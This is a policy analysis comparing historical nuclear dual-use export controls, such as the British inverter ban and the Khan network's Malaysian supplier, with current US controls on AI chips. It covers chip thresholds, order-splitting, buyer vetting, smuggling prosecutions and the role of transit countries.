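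The government also pressed Emerson to drop the deal voluntarily. Its personnel manager told the Guardian that the company's contract was with an agent, who might sue, and that Pakistan could easily buy elsewhere. "There is nothing magic about it," he said. He had a point, since a Foreign Office list named France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland as countries that could certainly make inverters, and five more that probably had the technology.

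Ministers accepted the cost to exporters, and controls on inverters took effect on 9 November 1978. Craig estimates the likely losses at only a few million pounds, if Emerson's case was typical. The government probably felt it could not give up much more trade than that for non-proliferation that year. It went ahead with selling Jaguar strike aircraft to India, a deal worth far more, although the sale made Pakistan more anxious about its security.

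Meanwhile British diplomats asked other supplier governments to impose the same control. They linked Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases of inverters to a plant for weapons-grade uranium, according to a US cable, Wilson Center's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan*. Britain had by then halted one sale through an "intermediary", presumably Weargate, but Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* notes that it had acted too late to stop a shipment. Most governments promised to cooperate. The West Germans were confident that their controls were already adequate, although Pakistan had made significant dual-use purchases there.

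### Why the ban came late

By the autumn of 1978 the buyer no longer needed Emerson very much. According to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, a paper in the Foreign Office files, the buyer already owned similar inverters from an earlier contract, had full information on the design, and had engineers trained to use, maintain and repair the machines. An ordinary electronics manufacturer could make more inverters, or the buyer could assemble its own from bought-in components.

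The paper also describes the jobs and profits Emerson would lose if the order fell through, so it reads like a case for allowing the export. But its technical forecast was right. The National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right* (2010) reports that Pakistan soon learned to copy and manufacture inverters.

To do that it needed the components, and in 1980 Canadian police found people buying them in Montreal. The buyers had sent ordinary electronic parts, many of them American, to Pakistan in a series of consignments, most of which had arrived before police intervened. Police arrested three men, and a court later convicted two of them on a minor export charge. Canada had agreed with the British warning about inverters two years earlier, but the warning was about complete inverters. These buyers wanted capacitors and resistors,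 which any electronics factory uses by the thousand.

No government could sensibly license every capacitor, so officials have to stop somewhere on the way down from the finished machine to its raw materials. A capable buyer can start shopping just below that point. Each step down takes him more time and skill, which helps enforcers. A ban on a part is most useful before the buyer has a working sample. The 1975 inquiry was Britain's chance to ban inverters that early, but almost nobody at the time would have thought it worth the trouble.

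### A longer list, or a rule about use

One remedy was to list dual-use goods as well as nuclear ones. Britain had wanted this in 1978, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt a dual-use list until 1992, after inspectors found how much Iraq's secret weapons programme relied on ordinary industrial imports. The list uses technical thresholds to exempt most civilian trade. It now covers inverters (which it calls frequency changers) that can supply at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power at 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency steady to within 0.2 percent. An ordinary factory motor drive runs well below 600 hertz, so the entry does not cover it.

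Honest exporters of goods above the threshold have to classify their products, apply for licences and wait, while a competitor in a country outside the group can ship at once. Britain's Department of Trade made much the same complaint in 1978. Officials at the Department of Energy conceded that a British control would be of little value unless other suppliers followed, though they still wanted one. The list is also public, so buyers can read the threshold too. Khan's Malaysian factory later made centrifuge parts from a grade of aluminium that was not controlled.

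The other remedy was the catch-all control, which requires a licence based on a good's intended use rather than the type of good. The United States and several European countries introduced such rules in the early 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. In the Emerson affair, Harris suspected what the inverters were for and said so, and officials agreed with him. Under a catch-all, they could have told him in writing that this order needed a licence, without listing inverters or explaining the decision to the country's other manufacturers.

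But a catch-all depends heavily on what the seller knows and is willing to admit. Harris had put a £2 million order at risk by reporting it, and a less scrupulous manager could have accepted the textile mill explanation. The rule also leaves honest companies unsure whether they need a licence, since they cannot look it up in a table. Big firms hire compliance staff to deal with this, but small ones may just turn down customers from certain countries, including innocent ones.

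In practice governments need both a list of controlled goods and a catch-all rule for unlisted goods intended for a prohibited use, because a seller has less excuse for overlooking a listed product than a suspicious customer. Under the catch-all, a buyer who splits his order into unlisted parts still has to deceive each supplier about what the parts are for, although a supplier of resistors in Montreal was unlikely to ask.

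### Drawing the line around a chip

A GPU is harder to build from parts than an inverter. A buyer cannot assemble an Nvidia H100 from off-the-shelf components, because making one takes some of the most advanced factories in the world. Splitting therefore tends to happen with finished chips, through the performance of each model and the size of each order.

BIS measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Since October 2023 the list has covered any chip that scores 4,800 or more.

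If that were the only test, a designer could cut an H100 into four smaller chips that scored about 3,950 each, and sell all four without a licence. BIS also measures performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has a density of about 19, and so would each quarter. The quarters would still need a licence, because the list also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. Milder controls apply to some chips between the limits.

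Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China, fell just below the limits in both tests, with a score of about 2,370. But it had fast memory, which neither test measured and which matters a good deal for running trained AI models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence anyway, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government was using a catch-all control to restrict a chip that the list's thresholds had missed. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. By July the government had said it would grant the licences.

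A chip remains controlled when it is built into a server, because the list has a separate entry for computers that contain listed chips. US export law normally disregards a small share of American content in a foreign-made product. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule makes no such allowance for chips that will serve Chinese customers remotely, so a covered American chip remains controlled even inside a machine built abroad.

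Some components have their own entries, including high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. When an outside factory makes chips to a customer's design, BIS also now presumes that certain advanced chips are above the performance limit and meant for data centres unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule gives the factory fewer ways to show this when the designer is not on an approved list. The presumption suits the problem better than a plain threshold because the designer knows the chip's performance and has a strong reason to understate it.

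### Ten shell companies or eighty-five

The diffusion rule of January 2025 included an exemption for small orders. In countries facing partial restrictions, each company could import up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year without a licence. That was about 1,700 H100s, which cost $42.5 million at the time. No limit applied to the country as a whole. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, thought this would probably be the weakest part of the controls. A smuggler could register a shell company online within days, for as little as a few thousand dollars.

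Burga proposed a cap of 200 chips in the less trusted countries. The table shows how each cap would affect a buyer who wanted 17,000 chips, worth $425 million, in a year. The $3,000 registration fee and the 5 percent risk of discovery are illustrative assumptions.

| | Cap of 1,700 chips | Cap of 200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies needed | 10 | 85 |
| Largest purchase by one company | $42.5 million | $5 million |
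| Cost of registering them all | $30,000 | $255,000 |
| Chance of at least one discovery, at 5 percent per company | 40 percent | 99 percent |

Registration fees are trivial in both cases, at well under a thousandth of the value of the chips. The lower cap works by forcing the smuggler to invent 85 customers, each with an address, a bank account and a plausible reason to need a few million dollars' worth of servers. The last row also assumes that each company's risk of discovery is independent and that sellers check small orders as carefully as large ones, though they may well not. If laxer checks on small orders cut the risk per company to 1 percent, the chance of at least one discovery under the lower cap would drop to 57 percent. That is still above the 40 percent for the higher cap, and one exposed company might lead investigators to the others.

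The lower cap would burden honest buyers in the same countries. Two hundred chips fill only 25 standard servers, so a university or start-up that wanted 30 servers would have to apply for a licence. Burga proposed keeping the higher cap for chips with approved security features, such as a way to check which country they are in. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to add such features.

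The rule was never enforced, so nobody found out how the exemption would have worked. In November 2026, BIS added five countries to its licensing rules, and all but Brazil were on Burga's list of places that needed the lower cap.

### Renting chips and buying them in California

Much of China's access to American chips has not obviously broken any rules, so it may not count as smuggling. There is now a dispute over how much of the renting of chips abroad was lawful before November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers.

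Renters can split orders too, and the new rule tries to account for this. The threshold of 12 million units applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, those that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by splitting its chips between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

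A Chinese company that rented a modest number of chips from each of several unconnected operators would seem to remain outside the rule, as long as no operator crossed the threshold. It would get less for its money, though, because the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly. Scattered blocks of a few hundred chips are more useful for running finished models or for smaller experiments. Splitting an order makes rented chips less useful than it made centrifuge parts, because Khan's customers could assemble the parts after delivery.

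The market reacted quickly. Deutscher (2026) cites a CNBC report in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia processors up for sale, including thousands of high-end B300s apparently meant for data centres with Chinese users. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. If both reports are right, rental was a large business, and some customers with no connection to China are probably waiting for their servers.

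Export controls apply to chips when they leave the United States, or when they later move between or within foreign countries. A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese parent. The 2023 headquarters rule does not change this, because it too applies to exports.

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two such buyers. One is RiCloud AI of San Jose, owned by the Shenzhen company Yuxing InfoTech. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, RiCloud is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia with access to its high-end processors, and Nvidia's public filings count sales to it as domestic. RiCloud recently agreed to lease $120 million of servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. The customer is unusual, but US authorities have not accused RiCloud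 or Yuxing of any violation.

The other is Aivres, a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List. According to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the findings, Aivres dropped the Inspur name after the listing in March 2023. The listing did not cover Aivres itself. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to South-East Asia. The recipients in Malaysia were Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide AI computing to Chinese customers including Alibaba.

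Under the new rule, Aivres would now need a licence to send the same computers to Megaspeed or Aolani. Its California address does not exempt it, because the exemption for American companies depends on who receives the goods. But Aivres can still buy the servers from Nvidia's suppliers and run them in California. It also appears to be free to rent them out from there to customers in China, since the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its target as data centres in "third countries".

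## Finding out who is really buying

In four US cases announced since November 2025, the defendants allegedly hid Chinese customers behind a property company, straw purchasers, Thai firms and false end-user papers. A seller or an official can test a declared buyer by asking who owns it, whether the order suits its business, whether it could house the goods, who is paying and where the shipment is going. Some of these answers are much easier to fake than others.

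### Who owns the buyer

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements, and some compare the answers with a local business register. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also collect the names of parent companies, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the business), with the size of each shareholding. Staff or specialised software would then compare these names with the US government's lists of restricted parties. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "medium" for effectiveness, one step above document checks. The software depends on the quality of its data, and a patient buyer can hide an owner behind several layers of companies.

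A new name can also help a buyer get past the lists, as when Aivres dropped the Inspur name. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* describes how Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, formed a company called Nettrix to acquire Nvidia chips after the United States had restricted Sugon. BIS's red flags for such successors include sharing senior managers with a listed company and ordering something that the seller originally designed for a customer who has since been listed.

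Until September 2025, a listing generally covered only the company named in it. BIS then extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties, in what exporters call the affiliates rule. The rule adds together the stakes of listed parties, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another. A listed owner could take a company out of automatic coverage by cutting its stake to 49 percent, but BIS also made part-ownership a red flag. An exporter who knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out the percentage. If it can't, it must get any licence it would need to sell to the owner, which takes time and may lose it the sale.

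BIS suspended the affiliates rule and its red flag in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so both are back in force unless BIS extended it. They matter less for AI chips than for other goods, because the 2023 headquarters rule already requires a licence to export chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. The red flag also applies only to foreign entities, so it is hard to use against a Chinese-owned company in California.

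### Whether the order suits the buyer

BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers to show how a product may not fit its buyer. The Florida and Alabama case, announced in November 2025, involves a similar mismatch. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

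The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, the model before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department gave no total value for the goods but alleged that the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

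The department did not say in its announcement how investigators first noticed the scheme. The most obvious clue was the company's name, since a realtor has no use for 400 data-centre processors. Prosecutors also charged Brian Raymond, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, with supplying chips to the group. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the indictment describes his company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs. Raymond was therefore best placed to question the buyer, but if the charge is true, he was working with the group.

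The group could easily have chosen a less suspicious name, since a cloud start-up with a plausible website would attract much less attention than a realtor. Avellar and Grunewald rate line-of-business checks "low" because a capable smuggler can set up or buy a company whose normal work would need a lot of computing.

The building that will house the servers is harder to fake. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a hundred of them need about a megawatt before cooling. An honest buyer can name the data centre and show a lease or an electricity contract. A reseller doesn't plan to run the servers, so the seller has to ask the reseller's customer for this evidence. BIS treats an order through a distributor as a red flag when the final owner is uncertain, especially for advanced computing goods, because a seller would normally know who will own them.

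### Where the money comes from and where the crates go

Payments can expose a false buyer when the money comes from a different country than the one the goods are shipped to. ALX Solutions, a US company in a smaller case from August 2025, allegedly shipped goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. But according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), prosecutors found that the forwarders never paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

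The original seller often cannot see this mismatch. In Operation Gatekeeper, the case with the chips declared as "adapters", Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global received more than $50 million from China. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025.

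The cover story in Gatekeeper was that the chips were for American customers, or for customers in countries where exports needed no licence. Prosecutors allege that the group bought through straw purchasers, who buy in their own names on someone else's behalf. A seller might see an American company paying for delivery to an American warehouse, which requires no export licence.

The clearest clues appeared later. At the warehouses, workers for Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. Anyone who looked up the supposed manufacturer should have become suspicious. After the authorities held some of the goods, Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly discussed what story might get them released. Prosecutors charged both men in late 2025. The Justice Department did not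 say which clue had started the investigation.

The payments in the largest of the four cases looked more convincing. Greg Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, after giving the manufacturers false papers about the end users. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. The money came from Malaysia, where the goods were sent, so comparing the countries of payment and delivery would have shown nothing wrong.

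A closer look at the payers might have raised suspicion. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the two payers as shipping companies, which are unusual customers for $176 million of servers. BIS's red flags also include any order whose final destination is a freight forwarder.

In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that they contained controlled chips. But exports to Malaysia generally needed no licence at the time, so the manufacturer may have been the only party with a reason to vet the buyer. That March, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

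This email is the clearest clue in any of the four cases, and its recipient worked for a foreign government. US agents arrested Lui two and a half years later, on 1 October 2026. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui's customer was the Chinese government, though the charges have not been proven.

### What the law expects a seller to notice

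Many of the US rules apply only to an exporter who has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, user or destination. According to a note for banks by the law firm Davis Polk, knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" of a violation, and BIS can infer it from wilful blindness or conscious disregard of the facts. A seller may therefore have legally known that his servers were going to China even if nobody told him.

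BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out what a seller should do, starting with looking for red flags in the information the seller already has. It lists 29 red flags. Many are about chip-making, but some would apply to almost any trade, such as a customer offering cash for something very expensive or turning down routine installation. If there are no red flags, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it.

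If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then reconsider everything it knows. It may ship if the answers explain the problem. If they don't, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known about the violation.

Under the guidance, a company also can't get around this by telling its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so an employer can face legal trouble over doubts that a salesman kept to himself.

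But the bar on "self-blinding" only stops a company from blocking information that would reach it in the normal course of business. It doesn't require a seller who has seen nothing odd to investigate. This limit is reasonable for a firm that sells thousands of ordinary products, but it also means that a seller may have no duty to question a smuggler whose paperwork raises no suspicion.

### From Nvidia to the last reseller

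Each resale makes it less likely that anyone with a duty to ask has seen a red flag. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, and then to a small reseller on another continent. Each company knows its own customer fairly well but hardly knows that customer's buyers. Because a company's liability depends on what it knew, that liability shrinks with every further sale.

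The reseller that diverts the chips is still liable, even if it is foreign. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but a criminal case against someone abroad usually requires extradition.

A server that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built with banned Nvidia chips recently turned up in Shanghai. A Gigabyte spokesman said the company had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If he is right, the manufacturer's export records could have been entirely accurate even though the server ended up in Shanghai.

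Investigators can also work backwards from the user. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, combined Chinese government records with company data and South-East Asian trade data, and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached China. One was direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. Sellers could use the same kinds of records to vet a buyer, but a record of an acquisition appears too late to prevent it.

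### The $170 million order

Vetting stopped the largest known part of the scheme prosecutors announced in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that Stanley Zheng, who ran a Hong Kong company selling fitness electronics, worked with two American businessmen, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. Lucas (2026) reports in *'Do Not Mention China'* that the men tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, starting in 2023. Of these, 600 contained chips that required a licence for export to China.

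The first known part was an order for 232 servers worth $61,788,560. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as probably Super Micro, based on the model number on a redacted purchase order. On 26 January 2024, the manufacturer wrote to English that it was worried the servers would end up in China. It had noticed that the emails were copied to Zheng's company, which was based in China, but not to the Thai company supposedly buying the servers.

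The chipmaker, evidently Nvidia, also had to approve the customer, and its staff were suspicious too. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. English tried again in April, asking for 500 H100s for a different Thai company and supplying a certificate that named that company as the end user. Nvidia says the men never received any GPUs from it.

This order failed because the Thai buyer was missing. Neither company needed special software to notice that a customer spending $62 million had taken no part in the discussion. The defendants had also been careless in private, but the sellers could not see their messages. In messages quoted in the charging documents, English wrote of some requested company details, "I fake these weeks ago", and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China. Agents found messages on Kelly's phone at Newark airport in February 2026, two years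 after the order had failed.

It is less clear who alerted the government. Lucas reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal law enforcement. CRN traces the case to an anonymous email that BIS received in early 2024, with screenshots of correspondence between English and Zheng. Both accounts could be true if someone at one of the companies sent the email, or if the companies made their own reports. Either way, the sellers' doubts stopped the sale long before anyone was arrested, which is good evidence that vetting can work.

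It worked under rather favourable conditions, though. The order was enormous, the intermediaries were clumsy and two companies checked the same customer. In the same month, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers through an established reseller for about an eighth of the money, and that order went through.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good check flags many honest buyers, because most buyers are honest. Suppose a seller screens 10,000 orders, of which 100 are bad, with a check that catches 90 percent of the bad orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. The check flags 90 bad orders and misses 10, but it also flags 495 good ones, so only about one in seven flagged orders is bad.

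The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes. The last row adds a second check with the same error rates, and the seller stops an order only if both checks flag it.

| | Flags | Bad orders caught | Share of flags that are real | Bad orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 585 | 90 | 15 percent | 10 |
| False alarms cut from 5 to 1 percent | 189 | 90 | 48 percent | 10 |
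| 5 percent of orders are bad | 925 | 450 | 49 percent | 50 |
| Two checks, both must flag | 106 | 81 | 77 percent | 19 |

Cutting false alarms and concentrating on the routes where bad orders are common both help a great deal. A second check clears most of the honest customers but lets nine more bad orders through. The figures in the last row hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same forged company register, the second adds very little.

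All these figures count every order equally, whatever its size. A seller that misses ten orders for one server each has done little harm, but ten orders like the Thai one would be worth more than $600 million. Large orders deserve a proper investigation even when the software finds nothing, though this again gives smugglers a reason to split them.

### What a seller gains by looking hard

The seller pays for most of this work. It has to call the 495 honest customers and delay their servers, and it may lose a few of them to a competitor. Tom's Hardware argues that tracing products to their end users would cost too much and might drive legitimate clients away. If the check exposes an illicit buyer, the seller loses that sale too. Asking questions can also increase the seller's legal risk, because a strange answer is a red flag that it must then resolve.

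The companies say they already check buyers carefully. Nvidia said the $170 million case showed that "our due diligence process works well". It has also described its reviews of second-hand sales as strict, according to Axios' *DOJ*, and promised to work with the government and customers to prevent smuggling of used chips. After prosecutors charged its co-founder and two others over a separate $2.5 billion scheme, Super Micro said it has a "robust compliance program".

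Nvidia is right about that order, but one refused order doesn't show how many others got through. In the Florida case, chips allegedly reached China through a distributor licensed to sell them. Senator Elizabeth Warren was also unconvinced, and said after the March charges that she and Senator Jim Banks wanted to freeze Nvidia's export licences until the company took national security seriously.

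Scandal gives sellers some reason to care who is buying. Super Micro's share price fell by 27 percent within days of the two March cases, and investors sued. But most of that fall was probably a reaction to the charges against its co-founder. A manufacturer that is merely deceived by a reseller still gets paid in full, and usually faces no penalty if it had no reason to be suspicious.

Governments can try to change this by telling companies what to look for, as BIS did in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Such guidance also makes it harder for a seller to plead ignorance later. Avellar and Grunewald go further, proposing that independent, BIS-accredited auditors confirm that sellers have vetted every customer who buys more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS would compare the audit reports with shipping records to find large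 customers whom nobody had vetted. The audits would cost money, but a seller could no longer save much by vetting customers less thoroughly than its competitors do.

### Khan's suppliers

Khan's European suppliers faced a similar choice, mostly under weaker rules. Some acted knowingly, such as Gerhard Wisser, who forged order forms to get vacuum equipment from Leybold Heraeus.

Leybold Heraeus was deceived in that instance, but it had long asked its customers too few questions. Albright and Hinderstein describe the company and its sister firms as major suppliers to secret nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan until an internal reform in the early 1990s. Some of its staff may have known where the equipment was going. The rest should have asked at least some questions when a customer in Pakistan wanted specialised vacuum equipment. Emerson's manager in Swindon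 had shown in 1978 that a seller could ask such questions.

Other firms had no realistic way of knowing. A European company that sold ordinary electrical parts to the network's Turkish workshops had a real customer with a real factory, and the order suited the customer's business. The sale would probably have passed every check described here. To see what the parts were for, someone had to look inside the workshop or open the crates when they reached Dubai.

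## Getting transit countries to enforce controls

By 1980, equipment from Canada was on its way to Pakistan through a Dubai firm, Jassim General Trading Company, according to reports Mishra cites. Canadian police could arrest buyers in Montreal but had no authority over a trading company in the Gulf. Dubai remained the Khan network's main transshipment point until 2003. Prosecutors in several of the chip cases allege that smugglers used Malaysia and Singapore in the same way.

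Transit countries attract smugglers for much the same reasons that they attract honest traders. A network gains most from a country with no law on the good, because nobody there commits an offence by making it or selling it on. Some countries control what their own factories export but ignore goods in transit. Many transit countries also have free zones, areas usually beside a port or airport where companies can land, store and repack goods without paying duty. Customs officers work mainly to collect duty, so they have little reason to open a crate when none is due. Where registering a company is cheap, a smuggler can abandon one whose name has become known and open another.

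Smugglers benefit when a transit country's government has little interest in inspecting cargo. Ports compete on speed, and searches delay legal cargo too. If officers miss an illicit shipment, the harm usually falls on another country.

### The SCOPE factory

On 10 November 2003, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited the director of Special Branch, the intelligence arm of the Malaysian police. Five weeks earlier, a search of a ship in Italy had found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company owned by a petroleum services group. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police published the results of the inquiry in February 2004.

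SCOPE had a permanent staff of about 30 at a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, and made precision parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir, Khan's organiser in Dubai, brought it a single order worth about RM13 million, or $3.4 million at the time. The staff believed the parts were for oil and gas companies in Dubai. Tahir also sent Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer, who set up the machine tools and became a full-time consultant in April 2002.

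The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal. According to the police, neither grade was controlled. SCOPE machined the metal into 14 types of part (12 according to a later paragraph of the police text) and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

Tinner gave the staff some reason for suspicion. He took back the drawings whenever they finished a part and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. Police also found an August 2002 delivery note for a consignment that was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, the Griffins' company, but that Tinner had redirected to another Dubai firm. That was four months before the first of the four shipments, so there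 may have been a fifth.

Customs officers would probably have been no better than the staff at identifying the parts. Police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear regulator and its nuclear research institute, and even they could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The regulator wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". An officer who opened a crate at a Malaysian port would have seen machined aluminium, roughly what he would have expected an engineering company to ship.

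The police also concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover such parts, and the country had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information about specialised nuclear equipment. The police complained, fairly, that most of the middlemen came from European countries that had accepted stricter rules. Malaysia detained Tahir in May 2004 under an internal security law that allowed detention without trial.

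The inquiry was politically awkward. Abdullah Ahmad Badawi had been prime minister for two weeks when the police briefed him, and his son Kamaluddin was a major shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The police did not accuse Kamaluddin of anything. But the finding that SCOPE had been duped suited the government, and the police defended the company more than they needed to, calling reports of the factory's importance exaggerated and writing that the action against the ship should be "viewed with scepticism".

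Documents from the metal dealer cast doubt on part of this account. ISIS, Albright's research group, obtained hundreds of them and published a few in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). One invoice from June 2002, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, includes tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy for the rotors of P1 centrifuges. Unlike the two grades the police named, this alloy was on international dual-use lists. ISIS adds that another Malaysian company near SCOPE made the rotor tubes.

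The police may still have been right that SCOPE itself could not make rotating parts, but they mentioned no second workshop. The invoice is better evidence than a police summary of what the dealer sold, so some of the metal probably should have needed a licence somewhere along its route. Singapore's strategic goods law did not take effect until January 2003.

### Resolution 1540 and the laws that followed

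The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police published their findings. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, it binds every UN member. Each state must maintain "appropriate effective" controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. It must also control the financing and transport of this trade, check end users and punish violations.

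The Council did not define "appropriate effective" or draw up a common list of goods. A committee reviews governments' reports on their laws but cannot impose penalties. A government could therefore comply on paper by passing a law and never train anyone to enforce it.

The United Arab Emirates passed a law in August 2007 that required a licence to export or re-export strategic goods. The United States probably sped up its passage. That February, BIS had proposed tighter licensing for a new group of "destinations of diversion concern". Many observers took the UAE to be the main target, though BIS never put any country in the group. The UAE also wanted nuclear power stations, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009.

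Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and includes a control list and a catch-all. If the CIA and MI6 gave Malaysia the same tip about SCOPE today, the police could stop the next shipment and charge anyone who knew what it was for. But before the tip, the act would have made little difference, because SCOPE's staff thought they were making oil and gas parts and would have had no reason to apply for a permit under the catch-all.

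Dubai's enforcement record since 2007 is mixed at best. The US Treasury still regularly sanctions trading companies there for supplying Iran and Russia. The authorities have a law against this trade that they can enforce, but Dubai's traders still make money from re-exports, and only the Emirati government can decide how many of them to investigate.

### American chips in Singapore and Malaysia

In 2024 an American exporter needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE, but generally not to Malaysia or Singapore. This may be one reason the alleged smuggling routes to China ran through South-East Asia instead of Dubai.

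The ALX Solutions case involved both Singapore and Malaysia. Freifeld reports for Reuters that the company opened in California in 2022, shortly after the United States imposed its sweeping controls. Prosecutors allege that its operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, exported chips and other technology to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports at least 21 shipments to companies in the two transit countries, and a falsely labelled shipment of H100s in December 2024.

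The charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's August 2025 announcement, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The complaint's claims are allegations. Customs officers in Singapore or Malaysia would not normally have seen the payments from Hong Kong and China, which are the best clue in the complaint.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, values the servers at $390 million. The men were still suspects when CNAS published the report.

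Fraud is a clever charge because the alleged victim is the supplier. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that Singapore itself restricts the chips or that its courts should enforce American policy. They do have to show that the defendant lied to the supplier, so they could not use the same charge against a buyer whose supplier knew where the servers were going.

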